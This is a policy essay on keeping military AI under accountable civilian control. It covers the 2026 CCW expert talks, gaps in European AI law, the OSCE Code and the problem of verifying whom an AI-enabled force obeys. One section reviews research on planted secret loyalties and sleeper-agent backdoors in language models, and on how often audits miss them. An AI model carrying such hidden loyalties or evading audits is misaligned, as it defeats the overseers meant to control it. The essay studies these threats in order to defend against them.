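Anti-coup rules take effect only after someone has tried to seize power. Rules on military AI could apply years earlier, while armies are still choosing what to buy and deciding who will command it. Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade, but they have focused mainly on whether a human controls the weapon and much less on who that person is and who they answer to.

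### A weapon can obey its operator and still serve a junta

Suppose a junta owns a fleet of armed drones. A trained officer chooses every target, understands how the drones work and can call off an attack at any moment. The officer takes orders from a general, who takes orders from the head of the junta. Human control of these drones is about as good as it could be, but there is no civilian control.

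Accountable civilians can also control a weapon that fires without anyone approving each shot. Some warships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. An elected legislature can decide whether to pay for such a gun, an elected government can decide when crews may switch it on, and a court can investigate if it hits an airliner.

Human control is a person's control over the weapon they use, while civilian control is about who gives that person orders. The two overlap because a human operator might refuse an order, but a rule on human control doesn't have to require many operators. If a hundred drones have one operator each, a hundred people must cooperate. If each operator supervises twenty drones, only five must cooperate, and a refusal is much less likely, as in the earlier example. Both arrangements could satisfy a rule on human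 control, as long as the operators can understand and stop what their drones do.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its parties asked a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems to draw up the elements of a possible international instrument. The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the result the following week at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

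The report has no legal force. The day before the talks ended, France reminded the other delegations that they were not writing a treaty, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). On the final day, Turkey stated for the record that the text created no new obligations and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, another UN transcript shows.

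The experts described a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by its operator. The chair explained that this depends on what the system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that can attack on its own would therefore still count, even if an army promised to keep a person involved. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that the wording, read literally, might even include sensors and analysis software that could feed such a weapon. States might then have to review the legality of those components too, although Sari thinks it unclear whether the experts intended this.

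The description would still not cover most of the AI that armies use today, because that AI writes documents, plans operations or manages supplies. It probably wouldn't cover the AI adviser in Forethought's scenario either, because the adviser doesn't attack anyone. It helps a coup by convincing soldiers that the coup has already succeeded.

An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows in detail what the experts had in mind when they discussed accountability. It provided that states should:

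- operate autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command and control;
- ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention;
- ensure that somebody can deactivate it in time;
- train its operators and commanders to understand what it can and cannot do.

States would also have had to investigate possible violations of the laws of war through "effective internal mechanisms". The draft did not require civilians to head the chain of command, and it gave legislatures no role. The word "civilian" appears only in provisions that protect civilians and their property in war.

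Armenia said that the draft of 3 September 2026 still included a responsible human chain of command, and welcomed it. The chair's summary of the adopted report mentions measures on responsibility and accountability, but no requirement of civilian authority. When the chair presented the 3 September draft, he said he had cut one paragraph to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Governments that worry about a technical document interfering in their internal matters would object much more strongly to a clause on who may command their armies.

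### What the negotiators cut

Negotiators removed several provisions that might have helped civilians indirectly. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the deleted references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria likewise complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, and Austria also wants one.

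Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란* summarises a more detailed account from the Washington Post. According to the Post's anonymous sources, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours revising the text in closed meetings, with around ten legal experts on each side. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The removed provisions reportedly included one requiring a person to review AI-selected military targets before an attack.

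Deleting the references to design and development matters for civilian control because a developer would build in a secret loyalty at that stage, long before any commander used the weapon. A rule that applies only once the weapon is in use would leave the army to discover what the developer had done. An investigator looking into an unlawful order would need traceability, which means being able to reconstruct how a system reached a result and who gave it which instructions.

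Human Rights Watch also reports that earlier versions referred to international law as a whole, while the final version refers only to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war and applies only in armed conflict. If a few robots surrounded a parliament and arrested its members without a fight, there would probably be no armed conflict, so humanitarian law would not apply. The broader reference would at least have included human rights law, which also protects people in peacetime.

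Even in war, humanitarian law regulates how people fight and has little to do with whether they hold power lawfully. A rebel group or a junta can meet the law's standard of "responsible command" as long as its commanders maintain discipline and punish crimes.

The Washington Post noted that the deleted provisions resembled the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and by late September the new version was still not public. The executive branch wrote the directive and can rewrite it alone. International wording would have been harder for one government to change, so deleting it makes the American rules a little easier to weaken, even though the report could not have bound anyone.

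### A two-year mandate without a promise of law

The experts asked the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026 to endorse their work and decide what to do next. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker compromise.

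In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a critic of the outcome, describes how this happened. By his account, a clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. During Friday night the proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still mentioned negotiation, prohibitions and restrictions, but Russia reportedly objected to all three words. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

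The experts will work during 2027 and 2028 on an instrument for applying humanitarian law to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

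The accounts agree that Russia and the United States opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Khaama Press and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) report that Israel also opposed it. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of human control. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* cites a Guardian report that diplomats accused Russia of acting in bad faith but thought the Americans had looked for a compromise.

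It is less clear who else was opposed. Antena 3 lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany as preferring a non-binding agreement, but also reports that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. Perhaps some governments would accept a protocol but didn't want to promise one in advance. Turkey's position is clearer, because Turkey itself said it opposed a binding instrument.

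Most parties to the CCW supported moving to negotiations, but the CCW requires unanimity. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 70 of the 128 parties in favour by September, according to Human Rights Watch. Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of binding talks during the conference, according to a Swiss press report quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. The Red Cross described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, in a statement quoted by Anews.

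States can get around the veto. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that any party to the Convention can propose a protocol under Article 8, and that a conference to negotiate it must follow if a majority of parties, at least 65, agrees. The 70 parties already in favour would be enough if they all supported the same proposal. States could also use the General Assembly, where none of them has a veto. However, its resolutions are recommendations, and a treaty from either route would bind only the states that joined it. Some of the states adopting military AI fastest are among the most likely to stay out.

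Whether the rules are binding matters less for civilian control than coverage of the conference suggests. Supporters of binding rules wanted law on which autonomous weapons are acceptable and how people must control them. Even if they had won every point, a military government could have joined the treaty and obeyed it while keeping officers in charge of its weapons. A clause on accountable civilian control would also be much harder to get through the CCW than a ban on certain weapons. China, whose army answers to the Communist Party rather than to an elected legislature, could block it alone.

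### Binding laws that leave armies out

Europe has binding law on AI, but it largely excludes the military. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or a private company operates them. The Act can still apply to a commercial model that a company also sells to civilian customers. Its requirements might therefore produce some information about a chatbot that an army uses, but they would not cover a targeting system built only for that army.

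The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, also adopted a convention on AI in 2024. It requires parties to keep AI from undermining democratic institutions, including the separation of powers. That duty would be close to what is needed to protect civilian control if it applied to armies, but the convention excludes matters of national defence. A court might decide that using an army's AI against parliament is not a matter of national defence, but the ruling would probably come too late to stop it.

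Governments had reasons for these exclusions other than a wish to avoid scrutiny. EU members have kept defence mostly in national hands, and armies cannot publish everything about how their weapons work. But a law can protect secrets and still require that a parliamentary committee see the relevant records in private. Neither instrument requires this, because both exclude the whole subject.

### Declarations that include armies

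Several non-binding texts apply to armies. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which other governments could endorse. It calls for military AI to operate within a responsible human chain of command, and for senior officials to oversee its most consequential uses. It doesn't require those officials to be civilians, so they could be generals in a junta as well as ministers who answer to parliament.

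The REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, have also produced voluntary texts about human responsibility and lawful use. NATO adopted six principles for AI in defence in 2021, including accountability and traceability. Because its members train and operate together, NATO can spread these principles in practical ways, such as writing them into its standards and purchasing contracts. But members have few ways to punish one another for neglecting the principles, and they cannot expel a member that neglects civilian control.

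These texts are easier to agree on than a treaty, and they can influence how a defence ministry writes its internal rules. They could also affect what an army does if its lawyers and engineers take them seriously. But a leader who wanted a personally loyal force would ignore the texts or replace the lawyers.

### The one code that asks who commands

The strongest international commitment on the subject predates military AI as we know it. In December 1994, the states in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted a Code of Conduct on the political and military aspects of security that commits them to democratic political control of their armed forces. The OSCE has 57 participating states, from North America to Central Asia, including Russia and the United States.

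The Code covers the army, paramilitary forces, internal security forces, intelligence services and the police. It requires constitutional authorities with democratic legitimacy to control these forces, and legislatures to approve defence spending. The forces must be politically neutral, and states may not tolerate forces that escape the control of the constitutional authorities. Together, these commitments come close to accountable civilian control. They go further than the rule in the ECOWAS protocol that armies must obey lawful civilian authorities, because they are more specific about where those authorities get their legitimacy.

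Although the Code predates modern AI, it applies to armed forces whatever equipment they use. A robot unit that obeyed only the president's office would be very hard to reconcile with it. So would a system with a secret loyalty to its manufacturer, because the constitutional authorities would not actually control it. At least in the OSCE's region, then, part of the legal work that treaty negotiators in Geneva have avoided is already done.

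The Code is weakly enforced. It is politically binding, meaning that governments have promised to follow it but are not legally obliged to. Each year, every state answers a common questionnaire about how it carries out the Code, including how it ensures democratic control of its forces. Other governments can read the answers and ask for clarification, but there are no inspectors or automatic penalties, and the OSCE makes decisions by consensus.

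Governments also write their own answers, and they describe their constitutions more readily than how power works in practice. Turkey adopted the Code little more than two years before its generals forced Prime Minister Erbakan from office in 1997. The generals worked through a council that the constitution had created, so an accurate description of Turkey's institutions might not have revealed much. Russia can truthfully report that an elected civilian president commands its armed forces, but that is not evidence that courts, voters or the legislature can restrain him.

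A questionnaire can still be useful to people inside a country. Ministries must put a claim in writing, and an opposition politician or journalist who sees it can ask whether it is true. The states could add questions about who can change the instructions of an AI-enabled weapon system, which civilian officials may see its records, and whether a legislative committee has examined how it responds to unlawful orders. Russia or any other participant could block a change to the common questionnaire, but a group of willing states could volunteer the information in their own answers. This would take little effort and would at least show which governments had no answer.

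The table compares the instruments.

| Instrument | Does it cover the military? | Does it require accountable civilian authority? | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW expert text (2026) | Yes, but only lethal autonomous weapons | No such requirement in the 2025 draft or the chair's summary of the final text | No, it is not a treaty |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Not AI used exclusively for military, defence or security purposes | No | Yes, but not against excluded military uses |
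| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Not matters of national defence | Protects democratic institutions, but not in this field | Binding on parties, with weak international supervision |
| Political Declaration (2023) and REAIM texts | Yes | No, they concentrate on human responsibility | No, they are voluntary |
| NATO's AI principles (2021) | Yes | No, though they include accountability | No, apart from peer pressure and NATO's own purchases |
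| OSCE Code of Conduct (1994) | Yes, whatever the technology | Yes | No, apart from an annual questionnaire and requests for clarification |

### Could rules on command and records help anyway?

A defender of the Geneva talks could answer that civilian control needs many of the things the experts discussed. A legislature cannot investigate an unlawful attack if nobody knows who ordered it. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argued that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over weapons. Mexico similarly said that predictability, explainability and traceability provided the foundations for human control and accountability, according to a United Nations transcript.

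Neither civilians nor officers can control a machine that can change its own mission and leaves no usable record. Rules against such machines would make it harder for a plotter to blame an attack on a malfunction. An officer who knew that the system recorded every order might hesitate to pass on an illegal one, which is how monitoring should work under Feaver's theory.

But the benefit depends on who receives the records. In the 2025 draft the investigations were to be internal, so an army could have complied by investigating itself and telling nobody outside. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of unlawful orders leave a usable record and that a body outside the chain of command sees 10 per cent of those records. That body would then have evidence in 5 per cent of cases. If a good traceability rule raised the share of orders with a usable record to 90 per cent, the outside body would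 still have evidence in only 9 per cent of cases. If the legislature instead gained access to half of the existing records, the figure would be 25 per cent, and with both changes it would be 45 per cent.

Traceability can also help someone abuse power, since a president who has taken over the courts could use complete records to find the officers who hesitated to carry out his orders. Similarly, a reliable way to switch off weapons protects the constitution if loyal civilians can use it against a rogue commander, but it could also let a plotter disable the units that resist him. The documents from the Geneva talks call for a human who can stop the weapon, but they don't specify which office that human should work for.

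Procurement is a better stage to join the two kinds of control. The UN disarmament office's meeting page (UNODA, 2026) lists a briefing by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on buying military AI responsibly. According to the briefing's description, procurement is when armies specify how people and machines will work together and carry out legal reviews. In many democracies, the legislature must also approve the money at this stage. It could insist that the contract give a committee or an auditor access to the system's records, and require consent from outside the chain of command to change whose orders the system follows. States can do this through national law without waiting for an agreement in Geneva, and the OSCE Code already gives participating states a reason to.

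An international rule would be most useful if it protected such access from a later government that wanted to end it. The current talks are moving away from such a rule. In September, Turkey said that nothing in the experts' text should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Governments have understandable reasons to guard these, but an outsider would probably need some of them to check whose commands a weapon follows.

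## Can outsiders verify whom an AI-enabled force obeys?

A rule about who commands military AI is of little use if outsiders can't tell whether a country follows it. Arms control treaties deal with this problem through verification, which *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines as any process by which states can assess one another's compliance. Inspectors have counted missiles and measured nuclear material for decades, but no treaty has yet required them to determine whose orders an army's software follows.

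They would need to establish at least five things:

- which model the force is running, and with what standing instructions;
- who can change the model or its instructions;
- whose orders the system accepts;
- whether it refuses unlawful orders, including those from people it normally obeys;
- whether the system that inspectors tested is the one that soldiers use.

Work on AI verification has mostly addressed questions other than whom a system obeys. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board on confirming how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly. A system could do well on all three counts and still obey a junta.

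### Software is harder to inspect than a missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recount that experts developed equipment to tell the two apart by measuring neutrons. Trained people on either side could check the reading against an objective standard. No comparable measurement shows whom a model obeys. Researchers can study the numbers inside a model, but Fujimoto and Benz think this cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

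*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear technology to military use, with possible equivalents for AI. Making bomb material takes large plants and leaves physical traces, which helps the agency's inspectors. A missile also stays the same after an inspector leaves, whereas an army can copy an AI model quickly, or alter it, without moving anything that a satellite could see.

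The system in use may differ from the one tested, even if nobody cheats. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that military AI can drift after deployment in ways its operators cannot detect, and that a weapon tested only in temperate Europe may perform worse in the tropics. Obedience is especially hard to test because inspectors cannot stage a real coup. They can run an exercise that resembles one, but they have to guess whether the system would respond the same way in a real one.

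A treaty could avoid some of these problems by using promises that are easier to check. Harack and colleagues point out that states can verify only claims with observable consequences, which rules out claims about intent. It would therefore be almost impossible to check a promise that an army's AI "is loyal to the constitution". Inspectors could much more easily check a promise that two separate offices must approve every change to the AI, because the approvals would leave records and involve people the inspectors could meet.

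Harack and colleagues think states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They are pessimistic about rules on AI-enabled weapons, whose verifiability they rate as "very limited" today and "limited" after the same five years.

### How well can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

Checking for a secret loyalty is the hardest part of the inspector's job. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehaved only when given a particular cue, and found that the behaviour could survive safety training. Other researchers later detected such models with fairly simple measurements of their internal activity. It is still unclear whether those measurements would work on a model someone deliberately trained to deceive.

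In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The researchers also analysed eight auditing techniques, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026). Three teams found the objective. The fourth could only question the model, while the others could also study its internal workings and training data. A foreign inspector would probably be in the fourth team's position, since armies and companies guard that material.

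One model and four teams are too few to estimate a success rate. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and was trained not to confess it. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make up to ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

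The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58 per cent. Success varied widely by behaviour and by group of models. Using only conversation, the agent found one behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and another in 17 of 64. The best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models but helped very little with the hardest. Behaviours that appeared in everyday replies, such as flattery, were easy to find. A loyalty that matters only in a constitutional crisis would probably be harder for an inspector to detect.

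In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built small models that favoured one politician in narrow circumstances and otherwise behaved normally, then tried five ways of questioning them from outside. When the auditor did not know which politician a model favoured, none of the 1,800 replies from the four main test models revealed the loyalty. When the auditor did know, the best method revealed it in 17 per cent of replies.

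That 17 per cent is about five replies out of 30, so an auditor who read all 30 would probably have noticed something. Knowing whom to suspect makes a large difference, and in an army the list of suspects may be fairly short: the president, the defence minister, a few generals, the head of the company that built the model and perhaps a foreign government. Lamerton and Roger also repeated one type of audit with four other politicians in place of the real beneficiary. The real beneficiary stood out from them on three of the four scores.

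An inspector could therefore work through the suspects one by one. Testing ten suspects in 100 possible situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations. A government could probably afford a search of this size, although Lamerton and Roger think brute-force searches quickly become too expensive. It would be harder to think of the right situation in advance.

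Auditors may also find a secret loyalty where none exists. In one test where the auditor knew which beneficiary and circumstances to check, a model with no planted loyalty still gave replies that looked loyal in 70 per cent of conversations. *AuditBench* gives no false-positive rate for whole models because all 56 of its models had hidden behaviours.

Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that an inspector sees a 10 per cent chance that an army's system has a secret loyalty. The audit catches 58 per cent of disloyal systems, as the best tool in *AuditBench* did, and wrongly accuses 20 per cent of the others. If the system passes, the chance of a secret loyalty falls only to

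(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 5.5 per cent.

If it fails, the chance rises to about 24 per cent, so roughly three in four accusations would be false. That might justify further investigation, but few governments would impose sanctions or shut down part of their own army on that evidence.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate 100 samples from each of three training sets that mixed planted examples with ordinary conversations. The monitor gave its highest rating to between three and seven samples per set, and between 33 and 71 per cent of those were planted. These counts are very small, and they warn that a more sophisticated attacker might get past such a check. But finding one planted example is enough to start an investigation, so being able to read the training data is a real advantage over only being able to ask questions.

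### What the proposed tools could show

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on tracking models and chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The table applies the main ideas to checking whom a force obeys, and adds logs and site visits.

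| Tool | How it would work | What it could show about command | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure logs | The system records every order and change in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed | Whose orders it has followed and who has changed it | How it would treat an order that nobody has given yet |
| Proof of which model is running | A chip computes a short code from the model's file and signs it; any change to the file changes the code | That the fielded model is the one inspectors tested | Whom that model obeys, or what instructions other software gives it |
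| Chip monitoring | Devices compare the chips' activity with what the operator declared | That a data centre is not secretly running something else | Much about a small model on a drone |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors visit data centres, bases and offices | Who holds the passwords, and whether a change really needs two people | What happens after the visit, or at a site nobody declared |
| Protected reporting by insiders | Staff can report violations without punishment | Unofficial access, secret instructions and plans | Anything known only to people who stay silent |

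Model audits are more useful when combined with proof of which model is running. If auditors thoroughly examined one copy of a model, proof that ten thousand drones were running the same model could extend the finding to all of them. Auditors can't do this with soldiers, because one soldier's loyalty is poor evidence of another's. But they would have to re-examine the model whenever the army updated it, and frequent updates could leave them permanently behind.

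The technical tools suit data centres better than armies. Baker and colleagues focus on computing that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, and accept that their methods may miss smaller uses. Small models may often be enough for narrow military tasks. Harack and colleagues note that a supplier could also secretly modify the chips before delivery. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) admit that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but argue that physical access can often replace them. That is plausible for a few large buildings, but much less so for thousands of drones spread across bases and ships.

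Insiders could report things that no device would record, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. But these programmes depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the people behind it. AI would reduce the number of people a plot needs, leaving fewer potential witnesses and fewer people who might refuse to take part.

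### Access that would help an enemy

Even perfect verification tools would work only if an army let outsiders use them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is a conflict between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but the same information can help the monitoring state win a war.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In a slightly simplified version, let *s* be the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *m* the chance that monitors notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Let *G* be the gain from success, *k* the cost of trying, and *R* the reward for keeping the agreement, which the state loses if it is caught or if its new weapons become known. The state has no reason to cheat if

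[*s* + *m*(1 − *s*)]*R* ≥ *sG* − *k*.

With invented values of 0.1 for *s*, 20 for *R*, 100 for *G* and 2 for *k*, monitors need at least a one in three chance of noticing. Suppose the access this requires would expose the army's weak points, and the most access the army can safely allow gives monitors a one in five chance. No agreement is then possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

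Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the most relevant of Coe and Vaynman's cases. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to organise his overthrow. Many people took the obstruction as a sign that the government was hiding something. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war.

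Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited only the building of large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor for itself. Satellite images cannot show whom an AI model obeys, so an agreement about military AI would depend much more on access that the army grants.

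That access would be unusually dangerous. To check whom a force obeys, an inspector would want to know who can change its software, how it recognises a valid order and how to shut it down. An enemy or a coup plotter would want the same information, so an inspection meant to protect civilian control could help somebody end it. Coe and Vaynman observe that inspectors may include spies who recruit sources or organise coup attempts.

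Test results can be sensitive too. If inspectors confirm that a weapon will not fire near hospitals, the enemy learns that its tanks are safer there. Inspections can also put commercial secrets at risk when an army uses a model that serves civilian customers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states do not want arms control to limit valuable civilian uses.

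In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues more hopefully that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. For instance, both sides could check a data centre together, run an agreed test inside it and let only the result leave the building. This might work for a large model that an army keeps in a data centre, but his earlier report with colleagues made an exception for mobile weapons. Hiding the details of a test also does not help if the enemy wants the result itself.

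### Checking the overseers instead

Outsiders could leave the weapons alone and check whether a country's own institutions are able to inspect them. Harack and colleagues concentrate on technical rules partly because there is already a well-established literature on how to verify rules for institutions and individuals. A review of domestic oversight could draw on it. The reviewers might ask:

- Can a legislative committee see the logs and test results of military AI, and does it have staff who understand them?
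- Can an auditor outside the chain of command obtain the training data and test the model without the army's permission?
- Does changing whose orders a system accepts require approval from outside that chain?
- How many requests for records did the defence ministry refuse last year, and why?
- Can an engineer legally report a suspected secret loyalty to the committee?

The answers would reveal little about how to defeat the army. Domestic auditors would do the sensitive work, with access to training data and internal workings that foreign inspectors are unlikely to get. Reviewers could also go further than the OSCE questionnaire, which governments fill in themselves. They could pick a military exercise at random, ask the committee to request its logs, and check whether the logs arrived within a week, without needing to read them.

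Such a review could probably have found, just by interviewing civilian officials in Poland's defence ministry, that the armed forces often kept important data from them. It would probably not have prevented the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey. Even a well-equipped committee might miss a secret loyalty in military AI, because auditors often fail in laboratory tests.

A committee can also have every power it needs and never use it, particularly if its majority owes its seats to the president. To detect this, reviewers would have to examine what the committee had demanded and whether it had ever obstructed a purchase. Their findings would be political judgements, and the government would dispute them. Interviewing staff also poses security risks. Harack and colleagues believe that transparency conflicts with security much more sharply in checks on personnel than in checks on hardware. Reviewers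 would therefore have to ask only about people's powers and procedures, not about what they know of the weapons.

The review would be most useful as a warning. Somebody can easily change whom a model obeys without any outsider finding out. Dismissing an auditor, changing the law or cutting off a committee's access is much harder to hide, because the people who lose their powers will notice and can complain. If a government took these steps before it had a force that obeyed one person, other states would have months to respond, rather than the hours a coup might give them.

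## Can states that supply weapons, chips or AI models set terms for civilian control?

Outsiders who caught a government dismantling its oversight of military AI would still need a way to make it stop. A state that supplies the army has leverage because it can withhold something the army needs. It can refuse to deliver until the buyer meets its terms. After delivery, it can cut off the spare parts, updates or remote access that keep the product useful. It can also build a lock into the product and keep the key. Any of these could lower *p*, the plotter's chance of success in the deterrence model.

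Governments have used all of these methods with weapons, but rarely to protect civilian control. Most of the evidence on how such terms affect foreign armies comes from military aid.

### Training foreign officers

In the 2015 financial year, the United States trained about 76,400 foreign students from 154 countries. One of its training programmes, International Military Education and Training (IMET), explicitly teaches human rights and civilian control, so it should be one of the kinds of military aid most likely to prevent coups.

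Savage and Caverley (2017) found the opposite in *When human capital threatens the Capitol*, which studied 189 countries from 1970 to 2009. Countries that received no IMET training in a given year had a 2.7 per cent chance of a military-backed coup attempt the next year, compared with 5.3 per cent for countries that received some. The risk still roughly doubled after controlling for wealth, past coups, military spending and many other factors. Savage writes in *Europe is training military forces in weak states* that the average country's risk rises from 1 to 2 per cent a year. If those risks stayed constant for twenty years, the chance of at least one attempt would be 18 per cent without the training and 33 per cent with it.

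Their explanation is that training strengthens the army in a way the government cannot easily offset. A government that receives money or equipment can spend what it saves on protecting itself, for example by building a second force to counter the army. But officers keep the skills, contacts and prestige they gain from training. Captain Amadou Sanogo, who led Mali's 2012 coup, wore a US Marine Corps badge from his training and had become popular with the troops as an English teacher. US courses also encourage officers to see themselves as a profession separate from the government. Huntington himself recognised that outside established democracies this could tempt them to intervene in politics.

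Savage and Caverley found no significant link between coups and other US military aid, and no link between training and coups that the military did not back. Both results fit their explanation. They also considered whether the United States trains more officers in unstable countries. In *Training the Man on Horseback* (War on the Rocks, 2017), they reply that it usually cuts training after a coup, which should make the countries it trains look safer than they are. That is a good reply about past coups, but the United States might also take an interest in armies that are gaining political influence for reasons missing from the data.

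Other researchers disagree about whether training affects the risk of coups. Savage and Caverley cite an earlier study by Ruby and Gibler that linked training to fewer coups, but it covered only senior officers at war colleges, most of them funded by their own governments. A dissertation, *Impact of Foreign Military Education and Training on Coups*, found no relationship between training and coups from 1991 to 2012. It attributes the disagreement to different data, definitions and periods, and warns against combining the Cold War with later years. Savage and Caverley say they found the effect both during and after the Cold War. It is therefore unclear whether training causes coups, but there is little reason to rely on it to prevent them.

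Training may still change what officers believe. In a survey of 350 Hungarian military personnel, published in The Conversation, the 140 who had trained in a US programme rated the importance of democratic values at 7.8 on average on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 6.1 for the others. They rated military intervention in domestic policy at 2.8, compared with 3.5. The researcher tried to correct for what people had believed before the training, but Hungary is a NATO member with little recent history of coups, and people who support democratic values in a survey might still obey a general who ordered a coup. The finding is also compatible with Savage and Caverley's. Training could make most officers more democratic and still make a coup more likely, because a coup may need only a few officers who have become better at seizing power.

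Some of those few may serve in elite units. *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes, 2026) argues that US counterterrorism strategy is raising the risk of coups across West Africa. It begins with Benin, where civilians had controlled the army for years before the coup attempt of December 2025.

*Institutionalized Defense Cooperation and Regime Security* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence from 160 countries between 1980 and 2010. Countries with at least one bilateral agreement on matters such as training, arms purchases or joint production had less than half the odds of a coup attempt. The paper suggests this is because a coup would endanger benefits the army receives only while a lawful government maintains the agreement. To deal with selection, it predicts a country's agreements from those its neighbours signed. This method raises the same doubt as Poast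 and Urpelainen's use of regions, because a calmer region could produce both more agreements and fewer coups.

If the explanation is right, the same benefits could also keep armies loyal to autocratic governments, around 60 of which had at least one agreement by 2010.

A supplier of military AI would probably train the buyer's officers to use it. Savage and Caverley's reasoning suggests that such training could increase the army's power over the government, even if it included lessons on the constitution. Training auditors, civilian defence officials and committee staff at the same time might offset some of this effect, though none of these studies tests that.

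### Screening units for abuses

The United States also screens the foreign forces it helps. Two laws named after Senator Patrick Leahy bar it from assisting a unit if there is credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025) explains that officials mainly look for torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance and rape by people acting with official authority. The State Department can resume aid if the foreign government is taking effective steps to bring those responsible to justice. The Defense Department can waive its version of the law in extraordinary circumstances.

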